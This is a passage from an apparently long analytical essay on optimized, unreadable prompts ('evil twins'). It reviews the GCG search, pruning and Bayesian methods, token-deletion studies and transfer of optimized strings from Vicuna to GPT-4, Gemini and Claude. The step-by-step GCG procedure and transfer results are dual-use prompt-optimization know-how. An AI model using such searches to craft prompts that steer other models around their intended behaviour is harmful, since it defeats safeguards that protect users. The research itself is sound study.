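A common method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which dates from 2023. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025), a follow-up to the work on evil twins, summarizes the steps as follows:

1. Choose an objective and express it as a loss L, a number that falls as the prompt gets closer to the goal.
2. Start with a string of tokens x₁ to xₙ, which can be arbitrary or a readable sentence.
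3. At each position i, calculate the gradient gᵢ of the loss with respect to the embedding vector e(xᵢ). Replacing xᵢ with another token v should change the loss by about gᵢ · (e(v) − e(xᵢ)). Shortlist the tokens with the largest predicted falls.
4. Draw a sample of single-token replacements from the shortlists, run the model on each new prompt and calculate its actual loss.
5. Keep the prompt with the lowest loss and return to step 3.

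With ten tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 320,000 possible single changes. Running the model on all of them at every step would take far too long, but one calculation of the gradient gives a prediction for each. The predictions are rough because they rely on the same straight-line approximation as Liu and Chu's account of sensitivity, and the embeddings of two tokens are usually too far apart for it to be accurate. Suppose the predicted drop in loss is 0.9 for "galaxy" and 0.7 for "star". When the program tries both, "galaxy" may raise the loss by 0.2 while "star" lowers it by 0.5, so the program keeps "star".

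These steps don't depend on whether a person could read the string, unless the loss includes a term for readability. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's weights, so researchers run such searches on open models.

### What the search optimizes

AutoPrompt, a search method from 2020, looked for tokens that improve performance on a task. It added "trigger" tokens to the input of models such as BERT, which fill in missing words, and used them to judge sentiment or to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy itself gives a gradient nothing to work with, because it stays the same until an answer flips. A search can instead use the probability of the correct label y for each training text x, given the added tokens p:

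L(p) = −sum over examples of log P(y | x, p)

*Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025) quotes "StaffAreaFocusHardware Advisory" as a string that works well for sorting news by topic. Such success is weak evidence about meaning, because the news story is still in the prompt and the added string may do little more than make the model likely to name a topic. Irrelevant instructions can work for a similar reason.

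A search can also aim at a single continuation a, with the loss

L(p) = −log P(a | p)

If a is "Sebastian Vettel", a racing driver's name, a low loss means that the string makes this name probable. Many questions have that answer, so a low loss doesn't show that the string has the same effect as any particular one of them.

The objective of the evil-twin search is to match another prompt's whole distribution of outputs. It is the only one of these objectives that corresponds to functional meaning.

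### The evil-twin experiment

To find a twin for a readable prompt p\*, Melamed and colleagues drew n responses to it from the model, d₁ to dₙ, and estimated the KL divergence of a candidate p by averaging log P(dᵢ | p\*) − log P(dᵢ | p) over them. Suppose three responses have log probabilities of −20, −22 and −25 under the original prompt and −24, −27 and −28 under the candidate. The differences are 4, 5 and 3, so the estimate is 4. The first term doesn't depend on the candidate, so the search only has to find the prompt that makes the sampled responses most probable, by maximizing the sum of log P(dᵢ | p).

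They did this for 100 requests from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, using 100 responses to each from Vicuna-7B. For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the responses and asked it for prompts that could have produced them. Some searches started from arbitrary tokens and others from one of GPT-4's suggestions. Here are the results for one request.

| Prompt | Origin | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | Original | 0 |
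| What is the star formation process? | GPT-4 | 0.7 |
| Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect | Search from an English suggestion | 4.4 |
| stronom hoofnaragotequectionroduction simaterial formed | Search from arbitrary tokens | 5.3 |
| Describe the process by which a star is formed. | GPT-4 | 13.2 |
| What leads to the creation of new stars? | GPT-4 | 16.3 |

The paper mainly compares the twin, at 4.4, with the English question, at 16.3. If the logarithms are natural, a typical response is about 80 times as probable under the original prompt as under the twin, and about 12 million times as probable as under the English question.

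These factors look enormous because the differences add up over all the tokens in a response. A total of 4.4 over 20 tokens would make each token about 25% more probable under the original prompt, while over 200 tokens it would be about 2%. The description of the comparison doesn't give the length of the responses, so we can't tell from the score alone how close the twin is. Ranking two prompts for the same request is safer, since both are scored on the same responses.

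The description also mentions only one set of 100 responses per request. If the same responses were used to guide the search and score the result, the twin's score is too low, because the search will have fitted chance features of the sample. (Melamed and colleagues did use a separate set for continuous prompts.) The bias is probably small compared with the gap. The score of 4.4 has an uncertainty of 0.2. If that is a standard error, picking the lowest-scoring of a million equally good candidates would lower the score by about five standard errors, or 1 point.

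### A weak rival

The English question is a weak baseline for the optimized string. The researchers asked GPT-4 for five brief prompts and picked one at random instead of the best. Their instructions to GPT-4 left out the KL divergence, which the search used to test its candidates at every step. The English question, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", also asks about causes, while the original asks for a description.

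A different suggestion from GPT-4, "What is the star formation process?", scored 0.7, much better than the twin. The appendix lists up to three of GPT-4's suggestions for each of the 100 requests, and for at least seven requests, one of them scored better than the twin from the standard search. For "Compute the sum of all numbers from 1 to 100.", GPT-4 recovered the request exactly except for the full stop, and scored 0.0.

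A paraphrase can also score badly on this measure even when it keeps the conventional meaning. "Calculate 7 multiplied by 5" means the same as "Calculate 7 times 5", yet its KL divergence is 4.7, likely because Vicuna repeats the question's wording in its reply. The comparison therefore shows that the twin predicts Vicuna's exact responses better than one English paraphrase does, but not that it conveys the request better.

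### Where the search starts

Starting the search from an English suggestion made a large difference. The twins from arbitrary tokens came closer to the original than GPT-4's suggestion for 54% of requests, barely more than half. The twins from an English start did so for 92%, which is unsurprising because the search began with the English suggestion and then improved it on the same measure.

The star-formation string began as "What leads to the creation of new stars?", so the search didn't have to find the words "of" and "stars". Other twins keep much more of their starting point. One twin, which scored 1.6, was for a request about a car-sharing platform and includes the phrase "data model for a driver on a car".

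Strings from arbitrary tokens are better evidence that unreadable prompts can work, because the search did not have to preserve an English sentence. The quality of these strings varied widely between requests.

| Request | KL divergence of the string found from arbitrary tokens |
|---|---|
| Explain what an API is | 0.8 |
| Define artificial intelligence in one sentence | 3.7 |
| Write a story set in a city | 4.5 |
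| Suggest an interesting book | 5.0 |
| Classify the statement "Dogs are better pets than cats" | 35.5 |
| Solve a puzzle about which day it is | 38.4 |
| Work out what fraction of a wall someone paints in 9 minutes | 55.7 |

The search did well where a topic and a type of answer nearly determine the response, and badly where the response depends on exact numbers or on how the words relate. These examples are only illustrative, and some strings may have failed because they were too short, since all of them seem to be about the same length. But the pattern suggests that a subject is easier to convey without grammar than a problem is.

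Melamed and colleagues found poorer matches with Pythia, a family of base models, when they searched for twins of passages from a common-sense test. The average KL divergence rose from 13 in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, to about 20 in the two largest, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion. The star-formation twin is therefore a better match than a typical twin.

### Attempts to make the twins readable

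Melamed and colleagues tried two ways of making the strings easier to read. One was to add a fluency penalty, which raises the loss for strings that are unlikely as text. The other was to restrict the search to tokens common in English.

The penalty usually made the match worse. Twins from the standard search were closer to the original for 70% of requests, and stronger penalties generally gave more probable strings but poorer matches. The penalty didn't produce proper English either. For the star-formation request, the search produced "D CreensiveSeqarfuce describing star* formed monde", although this twin scored 3.5, slightly better than the standard one.

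Restricting the vocabulary did no harm. The restricted strings beat their standard counterparts for 56% of requests, so the Cyrillic fragments and stray symbols that make the standard strings look strange aren't necessary. Some of the restricted strings are half readable. Most people could guess the request behind "Great country compare Chinese culture diff Our corresponding Japanesebt", which scored 4.3.

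Both comparisons are noisy because the three versions of the search often started from different GPT-4 suggestions. They also can't show that readable prompts match badly in general. The original request is readable and has a KL divergence of zero, so for every twin, at least one English prompt matches better. When a search with a fluency penalty doesn't find that prompt, the cause is a limitation of the search method.

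### Deleting words from readable prompts

A search can also begin with a good readable prompt and only remove tokens. Wang and colleagues' program, PromptQuine, does this to prompts made of worked examples, without using gradients. It starts with many copies of the prompt, repeatedly picks one that has done well, deletes between one and four tokens at random, and tests the result on a few labelled items. It keeps the higher-scoring new versions for the next round. At the end, it scores the best candidates on 200 labelled items and chooses a winner, which the researchers then test on separate data.

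The remaining tokens stay in order, so every result is the original prompt with some tokens removed. On six classification tasks, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved as follows.

| Task | One example: full | One example: pruned | Four examples: full | Four examples: pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 95.9% | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 66.7% | 86.5% | 74.0% | 93.1% |
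| News topics | 83.7% | 89.2% | 86.6% | 89.4% |
| Yelp reviews, five classes | 52.2% | 59.7% | 61.9% | 64.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 61.9% | 69.2% | 60.0% | 78.6% |
| Topics of Yahoo questions | 57.1% | 64.2% | 54.4% | 66.2% |
| Average | 69.6% | 77.5% | 72.0% | 81.3% |

With one example, pruning removed about half of the tokens. Pruning also helped when the model had to rewrite positive reviews as negative ones and negative reviews as positive ones. A combined score for the rewritten text rose from 54.4 to 61.0 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 4.6 to 33.3 on GPT-2, a much older base model.

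Much of the gain comes simply from using a search, because the full prompts were not tuned on the 200 labelled items. Promptbreeder is a fairer comparison, since it uses a language model to write and revise instructions and selected its best prompt using the same data. It averaged 75.8% with one example and 75.2% with four. The pruned prompts scored 2 and 6 points higher, respectively, so removing words worked at least as well as adding well-chosen ones.

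RLPrompt, an earlier method that builds strings from the whole vocabulary, produces much stranger prompts than PromptQuine does. Its prompts averaged 67.5%, lower than the full prompt with one example, so unreadability is not what makes PromptQuine's prompts good. Staying close to a readable prompt seems to have helped PromptQuine.

Some of the pruned prompts are still readable, although Wang and colleagues call them "gibberish". When the researchers shortened a well-known instruction to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", an older OpenAI model's accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 81.5% to 86.7%. The shortened version is ungrammatical but easy to understand. Pruned classification prompts also tend to keep the names of the labels.

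It is unclear why deletion helps. A full example may make one label too probable on every item, and removing certain tokens may happen to correct this. The large gain in classifying sentences as subjective or objective would fit that explanation. Accuracy still depends on format after pruning. When Wang and colleagues pruned prompts that used three different templates for the same inference task, accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 75.1%.

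### A search that rewards readability

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that unreadable prompts result from a badly posed problem. Many strings make a given answer probable, and most strings are unreadable. A search that considers only the answer has no reason to return one of the few that a person would write. They therefore add a second term to the loss for a question q and a target answer a:

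L(q) = −log P(a | q) − log P(q)

The new term is large when q is improbable as text. In Bayesian terms, P(q) is a prior, the probability of the question before considering the answer. Minimizing the whole loss finds the most probable question given the answer.

They also changed how the search proceeds. Their program starts with a question from a "reverse" model, which they trained to produce questions from answers. At each step, the program proposes replacing, inserting or deleting a token. It usually accepts a change that makes the question and answer jointly more probable. It sometimes accepts one that makes them less probable, which helps it leave a string that no single change would improve. The exact rule, known as Metropolis–Hastings, also corrects for how likely each proposal was. Over many steps, the program visits questions in proportion to their probability given the answer.

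They tested the method on 371 pairs of questions and answers, using a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct further trained on such pairs. GCG without the readability term made the target answer more probable than the original human question did, but its prompts were very improbable as text. The new method's prompts were nearly as fluent as the human questions and made the answer only slightly less probable.

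GCG with the readability term still produced gibberish when it started from random tokens. When it started from the reverse model's question, it produced much more fluent prompts and came close to the new method, though these prompts made the answer less probable than the human question did. So rewarding readability was not enough. GCG changes one token at a time and keeps the best immediate result, and there may be no series of such changes that leads from random tokens to a sentence. This could also explain why the fluency penalty had so little effect on the evil twins.

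A readable prompt can still differ in meaning from the original question. One human-written question was who won the 2018 French Grand Prix. For the same answer, Sebastian Vettel, the new method produced a question about the most professional racing driver of the century. Another of its prompts, "was the and fought in ww1 together too?", is hardly readable, and the answer listed for it is "France" instead of the Triple Entente. An automatic judge preferred the new method's prompts in 329 of 371 cases, but it was told to consider naturalness, which favours a method designed to produce natural questions.

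### The model's part and the search's part

The search explains why researchers end up with gibberish when readable prompts would do as well or better. Its loss usually ignores readability, and it changes the prompt in small steps, which makes readable sentences hard to reach even when the loss accounts for readability. These results don't show that models respond best to a private language. For evil twins this can't be true, because no string can match the original request better than the request itself.

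But a search can only find prompts that already work on the model. If Vicuna answered every unreadable prompt with nonsense or a request for clarification, no search would find an unreadable string with nearly the same effect as "Describe the star formation process". The existence of such strings is a fact about the model, and nothing in BayesPrompt contradicts it. BayesPrompt also targeted a single answer, so a search for readable prompts that match a whole distribution of answers would be a better test of how twins compare with good paraphrases.

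### How far premise 4 holds

Models other than Vicuna also have evil twins. In their 2025 follow-up, Melamed and colleagues searched for twins of 1,200 prompts on each of 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They kept a string if its KL divergence was 10 or less. The share that passed ranged from 44% for the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B to 96% for that of Gemma-2-2B. This cut-off is generous. At a divergence of 10, a typical response is about 22,000 times as probable under the original prompt as under the twin, and many ordinary paraphrases would also pass.

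They also trained a small model on children's stories with whole words as its tokens, which rules out word fragments. Of 5,000 prompts, 2,043 had a twin that passed. The twin of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass" is a list of 19 ordinary words and names that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw", includes "Tom", and does not form a sentence.

Premise 4 is therefore true of whole strings and their effect in the model used for the search. Those strings have no conventional meaning as sentences, and their effect is reliable in that it holds across many sampled responses. The language hypothesis can accommodate this only if readable remnants in the strings produce the effect. Rakotonirina (2025), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, found such remnants in the form of keywords at least loosely related to the output, alongside replaceable filler.

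The star-formation string optimized from arbitrary tokens is harder to explain under the weights hypothesis than under its rivals. The search had no English sentence to start from and could have used any token in the vocabulary, yet the result includes "stronom", which is most of the word "astronomy", as well as "material" and "formed". If the effects of tokens in Vicuna had little to do with their use in ordinary text, we would have no reason to expect pieces like these.

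## What the parts of an unreadable prompt contribute

Premises 3 and 4 of the argument against fixed meaning require examples of meaningless strings. An unreadable prompt is a poor example if its recognizable pieces produce its effect. Researchers have tested whether they do by deleting, replacing and reordering the tokens and checking the output.

### Deleting tokens

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, ran the most detailed tests of this kind, mainly on the base model Pythia-6.9B. They took unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, averaging 39 tokens, and had the model continue each one by always choosing the most probable next token. To avoid memorized passages, they dropped cases where the continuation resembled the one in the article. They then used a variant of GCG to search for ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations,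 which were usually about eight tokens long. This gave them 208 unreadable prompts.

These prompts are twins of the originals in a weaker sense than the Vicuna strings are, because only the most probable continuation has to match and the rest of the distribution can differ.

One of the original prompts ends with the name of a film critic, the word "wrote" and an opening quotation mark. Pythia continues with the verdict that the film is a mess but worth seeing. The unreadable prompt for the same continuation also ends with an opening quotation mark, and it contains "Ryan" and "critics" among stranger tokens.

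Rakotonirina and colleagues removed tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation did not change. They could shorten 73% of the prompts, by 2.6 tokens on average, so about a fifth of all the tokens were dispensable. In the film prompt, these included "proper", "SP" and "184". Digits, punctuation, pieces of code and similar tokens made up 47% of the tokens they removed but 24% of those they kept. The search always produced ten tokens, even when fewer would have worked, which probably explains many of the dispensable ones.

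The researchers could almost never remove the last token. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the unreadable prompts never occur in the Pile, Pythia's training text. But the last token of the prompt and the first token of the continuation form pairs about as common as those in ordinary text. For example, a prompt containing "autoimmune" and "antibodies" ends in "they", and the continuation is "attack the body's own tissues", so the two join in the normal English phrase "they attack". A person continuing "autoimmune, antibodies, they" might write something similar.

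Other results make unreadable prompts look more fragile. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched for 20-token prompts that make Vicuna and the chat versions of LLaMA-2 reproduce a chosen text. When they removed or replaced one token at random, over 70% of the successful prompts failed. This is consistent with the pruning results, since if only a fifth of a prompt's tokens are dispensable, removing one at random should damage the prompt about four times out of five.

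### Replacing tokens

Rakotonirina and colleagues next replaced each token in the shortened prompts, one at a time, with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the Pile. For 76% of the tokens, at least one substitute left the continuation unchanged. The number of substitutes varied widely, with an average of 303 and a median of 15.

Rakotonirina and colleagues call a token with few substitutes a key token. Its substitutes are often related to it in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". A filler has many substitutes, which usually have little to do with one another. Common fillers are digits, parts of words and surnames such as "Smith" and "Brown". They suggest that any number will do where the continuation depends only on the idea of a date or quantity, and any surname where it depends only on the idea of some person. If so, these fillers contribute something, though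 it is less specific than the particular number or name.

Only a small share of candidate tokens can replace a "filler" token, although the word can suggest that anything would fit. In their examples, Rakotonirina and colleagues set the threshold for filler at 50 acceptable substitutes, so 99.5% of the candidates they tried could not replace a token just above it. Even the average of 303 substitutes is only 3% of the candidates.

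This helps explain a result that seems to conflict with theirs. In the original evil-twin study, Melamed and colleagues tested whether a few relevant tokens drive the output while the odd-looking ones can be ignored. They replaced each of the first six tokens, one at a time, with a marker for an unknown token and measured the KL divergence. Replacing a token generally changed the effect of a twin more than that of an original prompt, and in Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2, nearly all of the twins' tokens made a difference.

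The experiment tried only one replacement, so another might have worked, and the marker itself may be disruptive. The KL divergence can also increase when the most probable continuation stays the same. Still, the experiment is evidence against the simplest keyword explanation, in which everything except a few words is noise.

### When one changed token changes one word

Some replacements change the continuation in a way that makes sense. One unreadable prompt contains "Phoenix" and ends in "effectively", and Pythia continues it with "making it the largest city in Arizona". When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto", the continuation became "making it the largest city in Canada".

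Neither "Arizona" nor "Canada" appears in the prompt, so Pythia isn't simply copying a word. It connects Phoenix with Arizona and Toronto with Canada, as it might after a grammatical sentence about either city. In another prompt, replacing "feather" with "bands" turned "as if they were a single bird" into "as if they were a single band".

To find out how typical such cases are, Rakotonirina and colleagues collected all the replacements that changed exactly one word of the continuation, about 3% of the total. They compared the words using FastText, a program that represents words as vectors and places those with similar uses close together. The new token was closer to the new output word than to the old one in 59% of cases, compared with 48% for the token it replaced.

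If the tokens had no connection with the words that changed, the two figures should be about the same. The 11-point gap suggests that output words tend to follow the meaning of the tokens, but the tendency is modest, and the link is much less clear on average than in the Phoenix example.

Most replacements changed more than one word of the continuation, though the scoring makes some changes look larger than they are. Rakotonirina and colleagues used BLEU, which measures how many words and short runs of words two texts share, from 0 for none to 1 for identical texts. One continuation changed from "the establishment of a police force" to "the appointment of a police magistrate". The two versions scored 0.19, which the researchers class as a strong effect, although the subject is nearly the same.

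### Changing the order

The order of the tokens before the last one matters. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled all the tokens, the average BLEU score fell to 0.03, and shuffling all except the last lowered it almost as far, to 0.06. They had expected order to matter little, as it would if the earlier tokens were only a list of keywords.

One possible reason is that shuffling breaks up words made of several tokens. Unreadable prompts also show faint traces of normal word order. When a pair of neighbouring tokens from a prompt occurred in the Pile, in either order, the prompt had them in the more common order 60.5% of the time.

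Ordinary prompts did equally badly after pruning and shuffling, with scores of 0.02 and 0.03. These scores are all too close to zero to show which kind of prompt depends more on order. Melamed and colleagues' comparison, based on the KL divergence, is more informative, but its results differ between models. In the Pythia models, shuffling changed the effect of almost every ordinary prompt more than that of its twin. Vicuna showed no clear difference when the search began from arbitrary tokens, and in Mistral-7B the twin was more sensitive in about three quarters of pairs.

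### The same tests on ordinary prompts

The deletion and replacement results would mean little if ordinary sentences behaved completely differently, so Rakotonirina and colleagues ran the same tests on the Wikipedia prompts. They could shorten more than 99.5% of these prompts without changing the continuation, removing 61% of the tokens on average.

Some of what remained was ungrammatical. One prompt includes "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", which Pythia continues with "of which would come from the Treasury". The continuation stays the same when "the Government for" is removed, which leaves the ungrammatical "appealed to additional funding". As before, the last token was the hardest to remove, and some tokens had a few related substitutes while others had many unrelated ones.

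With Wikipedia text, much as with unreadable prompts, a model's output depends on the last token, while many other tokens have little effect. This pattern is therefore not a sign that the model processes unreadable prompts in a special way. It also helps explain how a search can produce gibberish. If the model responds to a few informative words and a suitable ending, the search doesn't have to supply the grammar in between.

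The 61% figure isn't directly comparable to the fifth of tokens that were dispensable in the unreadable prompts, because the ordinary prompts were about four times as long, and a 39-token passage usually contains more than a model needs to predict the next eight tokens. After pruning, the ordinary prompts still had about 15 tokens on average and the unreadable ones about 8.

Rakotonirina and colleagues repeated the experiments on five other models and got mostly similar results. The main exception was OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only instruction-tuned model. They could shorten just 27% of its unreadable prompts, compared with 60% to 86% for the other four models, while its ordinary prompts still lost more than half of their tokens. With only one instruction-tuned model and 104 prompts, it's hard to say whether instruction tuning is the cause.

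### Clues to the kind of document

A token can be useful even if a person would not put it in a request. Cherepanova and Zou's prompts shared only about 2 of their 20 tokens with the text they were meant to produce, and prompts with more shared tokens were not significantly more successful. But prompts for sentences from Wikipedia often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which never appeared in those sentences, and prompts for news headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title".

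The training-text hypothesis predicts this kind of clue. "Wiki" is good evidence that the document is an encyclopedia article, so it makes an encyclopedia's typical first sentence more probable. Its conventional meaning is relevant to the output, but as evidence about the document rather than as part of an instruction.

Cherepanova and Zou also measured how predictable each token is from the one before it. They used the conditional entropy, which for neighbouring tokens x and y is

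H(Y | X) = −sum over x, y of P(x, y) × log P(y | x)

Higher entropy means the second token is harder to predict from the first. For LLaMA-2-7B, the reported entropy is 13.35 for random strings, 13.08 for optimized prompts and 12.06 for ordinary prompts. On this measure, optimized prompts are about a fifth of the way from random strings to ordinary prompts. The estimates are rough because most pairs of tokens occur only once in a sample of a few hundred short prompts.

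Unreadable prompts also use rarer tokens than ordinary prompts do. In their 2025 follow-up, Melamed and colleagues measured how evenly the twins and the original prompts use different tokens, on a scale where 1 means that every token is equally common. For Pythia-1.4B, the twins scored 0.93 and the original prompts 0.80. The researchers suggest that training may have adjusted rare tokens too little, which could give those tokens more influence during the search.

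The search method could explain the rare tokens more simply. It starts from arbitrary tokens and isn't biased toward common ones. Most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare, so a string of random tokens would also contain many rare ones. Unless twins contain even more rare tokens than random strings do, the rare tokens are weak evidence about what the model responds to.

### Evidence for a separate way of processing

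*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, reached a less reassuring conclusion. It compared how two base models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, process three kinds of prompt when completing facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. The three kinds were prompts written by people, five-token prompts found by AutoPrompt, and continuous prompts of five vectors.

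| Kind of prompt | Accuracy, OPT-350m | Accuracy, OPT-1.3b |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 29.5% | 28.8% |
| Optimized tokens | 43.4% | 46.1% |
| Continuous | 54.9% | 58.0% |

The optimized prompts had an advantage because the search used up to 1,000 known facts of each type, while the people who wrote prompts had no such feedback from the models. The scoring rule probably widened the gap. An answer counted only if the right name was the most probable next token in the whole vocabulary, so a prompt that made the model begin with "the" got no credit. The search can find prompts that make the name come first. The prompt for continents puts "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" after the name of the place. This is hardly English, but "Antarctica" is an example of the kind of answer required.

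To compare the processing, Kervadec and colleagues looked at units inside the models, each of which produces a number in response to the input. They counted a unit as active for a prompt if its number was above zero for more than a fifth of the places or other subjects they inserted. For two prompts that activate the sets of units A and B, the overlap is

overlap = number of units in both A and B / number of units in A or B

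If two prompts each activate 100 units and share 30 of them, the overlap is 30/170, or 18%. Overlap averaged 33% to 66% between prompts of the same kind and 13% to 26% between prompts of different kinds. At every layer, a simple classifier could also identify a prompt's kind from its active units, even for types of fact it had not seen in training.

Kervadec and colleagues suggest that only human-written prompts use a "genuinely linguistic circuit", based on which words most strongly activate the units typical of each kind of prompt. In OPT-350m, the units typical of human prompts responded to words like "noticed" and "really", and those typical of optimized tokens responded to programming terms like "iterator". But only four units in each model counted as typical of optimized tokens. In OPT-1.3b, the words that activated those four units included many more ordinary ones, and the overlap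 between different kinds of prompt also tended to be higher. The difference between human and optimized prompts may therefore shrink in larger models, though two small models are not enough to establish a trend.

Their control experiment is more convincing. They ran the same searches on three untrained copies of OPT-1.3b with random weights. The optimized token prompts then scored 0% in nearly every case, and the continuous ones could at best make the model repeat the most common answer. This shows that the searches have to use something the model has learned to create these effects.

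### Removing the features that differ

In a follow-up, Melamed and colleagues ran a stronger test of whether unreadable prompts rely on a separate pathway. They recorded the model's internal numbers, or features, at the last token of each prompt and found the features that differed most between twins and original prompts. A classifier could accurately tell the two apart using a small number of these features.

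They then set the distinguishing features to zero and compared the model's ten most probable next tokens. If only unreadable prompts relied on these features, removing them should disrupt the predictions for the twins and largely spare those for the originals. Removing them did disrupt predictions more than zeroing random features, but in most layers it affected both kinds of prompt about equally. In the later layers of some models, the effect seemed to be larger for the twins.

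They also converted every layer's output into a prediction of the next token and compared the predictions for the two prompts in each pair. In instruction-tuned models, the two predictions started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. In base models, they tended to differ from the start.

The agreement at the end is expected, because Melamed and colleagues had kept only the twins whose outputs matched the originals well enough. The earlier difference is useful because it shows that two prompts can produce similar outputs without having similar representations along the way.

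### Why different activations need not mean different meanings

Functional meaning depends only on the output distribution, so a difference inside the model doesn't by itself change the functional meaning. Such differences can have ordinary causes. A model that reads a request in French has to keep track of the language because it will probably reply in French, even if it would give the same facts in answer to an English request.

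The format classifier of Sclar and colleagues showed that LLaMA-2-7B's final vector also differs between format variants with the same conventional meaning. If every detectable difference were a difference in meaning, "passage:" and "PASSAGE:" would mean different things. The differences can still matter, though. When the classifier could use only the two main directions in which the vectors varied, its accuracy correlated with the spread in scores, at 0.42 for prompts with one solved example and 0.56 for prompts with five.

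In Kervadec and colleagues' own data, the overlap in active units between an unreadable prompt and a readable one barely predicts whether the model will answer both the same way. Among human-written prompts, greater overlap went with more agreement in the answers, with correlations of 0.66 in OPT-350m and 0.60 in OPT-1.3b. Between human-written prompts and optimized tokens, the correlations were only 0.01 and 0.13.

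A classifier can also succeed for superficial reasons. Cherepanova and Zou found that optimized, ordinary and random prompts form separate groups on a map of LLaMA-2-7B's final vectors. But every ordinary prompt began with "Repeat this sentence:", which would be enough to group them. Melamed and colleagues' classifier used features at the last token, where many twins have unusual punctuation, so its success may partly reflect that punctuation.

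In one of their comparisons, the classifier performed at about chance at separating ordinary prompts from random strings, which look even less like English than twins do. This result is hard to explain on any account, but it shows that the classifier wasn't simply detecting that the twins are unreadable.

### What the single tokens support

The evidence from tokens and from activations is compatible, since a model could process garbled text in an unusual way and still connect "Toronto" with Canada. The token evidence is more useful for judging between the hypotheses about meaning, because each hypothesis predicts that different tokens should matter.

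Contrary to the language hypothesis, many nonsense tokens could not be deleted without loss, and a readable word that remains in the prompt is not always important. Melamed and colleagues measured each token's influence as the KL divergence that results from deleting it. In the children's-story sentence about Tom playing in the grass, "Tom" scored 7.65. It is the only word the sentence shares with its unreadable twin, but in the twin it scored lower than "dancers" (0.74), "Bee" (2.75) and the final full stop (16.23).

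A full stop can have such a large influence because it determines how the output begins. Without it, the model may first have to finish the sentence. This grammatical effect is about as strong in the original, where the full stop scored 14.80.

The weights hypothesis goes too far in predicting that nothing outside the model shows which tokens matter. In a twin of a request to construct a web address, the most influential token after the final punctuation was "URL". Rakotonirina and colleagues also labelled the tokens in their prompts by hand as important or unimportant. Those they considered important had a median of 2 substitutes, and the rest had 35. (The text of the paper gives 15 for the rest, which is the median for all tokens.) But they labelled the tokens after seeing the continuation, and recognizing relevant tokens once the output is known is much easier than predicting the output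 from the string.

The training-text hypothesis fits these results best, since under it tokens work through their associations and grammar can matter less. It is also the easiest to fit to results after the fact, because one can find some association between almost any two words. A fairer test would be to exclude related words from the search and see whether it still succeeds.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came close to such a test in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They turned short texts, including arithmetic problems, into unreadable versions from which a model could reconstruct the original. They then deleted one token at a time from the unreadable arithmetic problems. Deleting a token that also occurred in the readable version generally changed Llama-3-8B-Instruct's final vector more than deleting any other token. This result was likely from the outset,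 because the search for unreadable versions began with the original's words in random order. They report much worse results when the search started without those words and was barred from using them. Even that search could use synonyms and other related words, so the strings it produced could also have worked by association.

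## Whether unreadable prompts carry over from one model to another

Transfer between models is the strongest test of the weights hypothesis, because a string that works on two models must owe part of its effect to something they share. But the results are easy to misread. A string can transfer just because it contains half of an English sentence, and a prompt tuned to one model can stop helping on another that interprets it correctly.

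### Evil twins on other models

Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins they had found on Vicuna-7B, unchanged, to 14 models, including Vicuna-7B. GPT-4 then rated whether each response answered the original readable request faithfully, got the general idea, or was completely wrong.

| Model | Top rating | Middle rating | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (used in the search) | 71 | 22 | 7 |
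| Llama-2-7B-chat | 64 | 28 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 8 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 7 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 8 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 5 | 59 |

The strings earned the top rating 71 times on the model they came from and 75 times on Gemini Pro, so there was no measurable loss on Gemini Pro. Each count has a standard error of 4 or 5, so GPT-4's shortfall could be chance, but Claude 3 Haiku's shortfall is too large for that.

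Gemini, GPT-4 and the two Claude models seldom got the middle rating. They may have either worked out the request or replied that they didn't understand it, and the judge would have to give the second kind of reply the lowest rating. Haiku's low score could then partly reflect how readily it asks for clarification.

All 100 searches started from an English suggestion by GPT-4, and much of that English remained in the twins. For a request about the problems that AI could cause, the twin includes "problem", "caused", "To use" and "AI". Another twin begins "Write a customer service response" and ends with "received the wrong item?" For a question about the saying "I see not the waves but the hand of God", the search returned GPT-4's suggestion unchanged, so this twin is an ordinary English sentence.

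The table therefore shows that many models can answer requests in badly damaged English. Showing more than that would require ratings of GPT-4's suggestions before the search altered them, and of strings the search produced from arbitrary starting tokens.

### Larger and smaller models

Melamed and colleagues tested strings that started from arbitrary tokens, but only within the Pythia family, whose models were all trained on the same text in the same order. They concluded that strings found on large models work very well on small ones, and that strings transfer less well from small models to large ones. These are some of the average KL divergences from the original prompts.

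| Model used in the search | Tested on 70M | Tested on 410M | Tested on 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 13.3 | 22.9 | 28.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 16.7 | 16.2 | 22.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 18.0 | 20.9 | 19.7 |

The conclusion about transfer between models is based on dividing a string's divergence on the new model by its divergence on the model used in the search. This ratio is 2.1 from the 70M model to the 6.9B model and 0.9 in the other direction. But larger models tend to have higher divergences even with their own strings, so the ratio makes any move to a larger model look bad.

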